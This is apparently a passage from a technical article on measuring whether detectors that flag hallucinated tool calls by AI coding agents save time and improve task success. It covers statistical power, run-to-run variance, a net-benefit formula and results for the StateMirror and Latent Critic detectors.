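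The 0.35-second limit assumes that all 475 runs averaged 56 actions, but that average comes from the 79 triggered runs. With ten actions per run, as in the trial on 385 tasks, the limit would rise to about 1.9 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the warnings caused the whole time saving. If they saved only the 44 seconds explained by fewer steps, the limit would fall to 0.13 seconds. Finally, the calculation assumes that the agent waits for every check and that another detector would catch the same hallucinations and raise the same false alarms.

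### What 79 tasks can show about success

In each mode, 48 tasks succeeded, but they may not have been the same 48. Intervention could, for example, have caused five tasks to succeed and five others to fail. Shan and colleagues don't report how many outcomes changed, and the uncertainty in the comparison depends on that number.

Yang and colleagues report that, with short reminders, 15 combinations of task and model went from failure to success and 11 went from success to failure, so 26 of 270 outcomes changed. If the same share changed in StateMirror's trial, about eight of the 79 outcomes would change, and the 95% interval for the change in success rate would run from about −7 to +7 percentage points.

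McNemar's test is the usual test for such pairs. *FlowPlan* (2026), a study of planning for coding agents, uses it to compare success rates. The test considers only the tasks whose outcome changed and measures whether gains and losses are more unequal than chance would likely produce. If about 10% of outcomes changed, an evaluator would need roughly 310 triggered tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain. At StateMirror's trigger rate, collecting them would take almost 1,900 runs.

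#### Variation between identical runs

Some task outcomes change from run to run even without a detector. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. With identical settings, the highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For one agent, about 37% of tasks would succeed in some but not all of five attempts. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which should make a model choose the same words each time, didn't remove the variation. In one case, two runs matched for 93 tokens, then searched for the same code in different ways, and only one fixed the bug.

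The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. On 79 similar tasks it would be about 3.8 points, or three tasks. This variation also affects the shares of rescued and spoiled runs in Vasudev and colleagues' formula, since some successful runs would have failed on a second attempt even without the critic. Comparing two sets of runs without it would show how many.

Token use also varies between runs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most expensive of four runs on the same task typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, which implies a standard deviation of roughly a third of the mean. With one run per mode on 79 tasks, the margin of error for the 11.8% token saving would be about 10 percentage points either way. Sharing the first part of each run should reduce that margin, but a few very long tasks could increase it.

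Repeated runs reduce this noise. An evaluator could continue each triggered run five times in each mode, average the results for each task, and bootstrap over tasks. But more repeats can't replace more tasks, because a warning may help on some tasks and not on others. Drawing a conclusion about a single task takes many repeats. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) estimated that distinguishing the agents it tested on one machine-learning task would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

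### Calculating the net benefit

The time a detector saves or costs can be written as

net benefit = recovery cost avoided − checking cost − cost of false alarms.

For a run of *n* actions with prevalence π, recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a mean blocking check time of *d*, this becomes

net benefit per run = nπrS − nd − n(1 − π)fL,

where S is the average time saved by a correct warning and L is the average time lost to a false alarm.

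To estimate S, the evaluator can continue runs from correctly flagged actions with and without the block. Logs of past recoveries give only a rough upper estimate, because after a warning the agent still needs time to write a replacement and sometimes gets it wrong. The estimate should also use the mean number of tokens used per recovery, which is about 35,000 based on Shan and colleagues' totals, rather than the median of 22,400.

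Timing complete runs shows how much time checking adds. To estimate *f*, the evaluator needs labelled ordinary actions. To estimate *L*, the evaluator continues runs from false alarms, both with and without the block. If there are too few false alarms, the evaluator can block some correct actions at random and show the agent a plausible but wrong warning.

StateMirror's trial measured the first and third terms together, because the 79 runs included every run with a blocked action, whether the warning was right or wrong. The two terms add up to 19.4 seconds per run. StateMirror checked actions in both modes, so we still have to subtract the time spent checking, about 3.5 seconds per run. That leaves a net benefit of about 16 seconds per run.

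A detector with more false alarms could easily lose much of that gain. At a false-positive rate of 1%, if each false alarm adds one 13-second step, the loss would be about 7 seconds per run.

Changes in task success can matter more than the time saved. The margin of 7 points on 79 tasks corresponds to about 1.2 points over all 475 runs. If each failed task takes up half an hour of an engineer's time, this margin equals 21 seconds per run in either direction. That is more than the net saving, so the trial can't rule out a net loss.

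*Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a checker for benefit instead of accuracy, using labels for whether stopping an action would help complete the task more than letting the agent recover alone. These labels are judgments, because each recorded run shows only what happened after one choice. The paper reports gains of up to 14% on 50 coding tasks, which would be seven tasks if the figure is in percentage points.

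A company with enough users can measure the overall effect directly. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) split live traffic at Meta equally between coding agents with and without automatic warnings for 15 days. An LLM judge found that 91% of agents recovered after a single warning, but some might have recovered without it. Comparing the two groups accounts for this, and the group with warnings had significantly fewer tool-call failures, tokens per session and interventions by engineers.

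### The Latent Critic's effect on tasks

StateMirror's warnings saved time with no measured gain in success, but the Latent Critic's warnings raised success on tasks like those used in training. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh compared an agent without intervention, one that received only a general error after a block, and one that was told which parameter was ungrounded. The table shows the results on 500 such tasks. Precision is the share of executed parameters that were correct, and recall is the share of required parameters that the agent supplied correctly.

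| | No intervention | General error | Parameter named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |
| Parameter precision | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Parameter recall | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Parameter F1 | 52.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |
| Correct calls blocked | – | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Recovery after a block | – | 23.9% | 37.0% |

F1 and recovery were clearly better when the error named the parameter than when it was general. The difference in completed tasks, 22.1% against 20.3%, is within the reported uncertainty. Both versions used the same detector, yet the general error led to three times the rate of wrongly blocked calls. Agents that received it often kept guessing new values, which changed the calls the detector checked. A false-positive rate measured on recorded calls may therefore change once the detector starts blocking.

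The gain in success may depend on the type of error. A command that names a missing file fails visibly, so the agent can often recover without a detector. But a booking with an invented date can go through without an error message, leaving the agent no reason to correct it.

On 200 tasks from the separate ToolAlpaca collection, the agent succeeded only about 2% of the time, with or without the Critic. Naming the parameter raised precision from 52.5% to 66.8%, so the agent made fewer unsupported calls, but the Critic also blocked 13.2% of correct calls. Only 27% of the failed runs contained a wrong tool or an ungrounded parameter, so even a perfect detector of those errors could not have rescued the rest.
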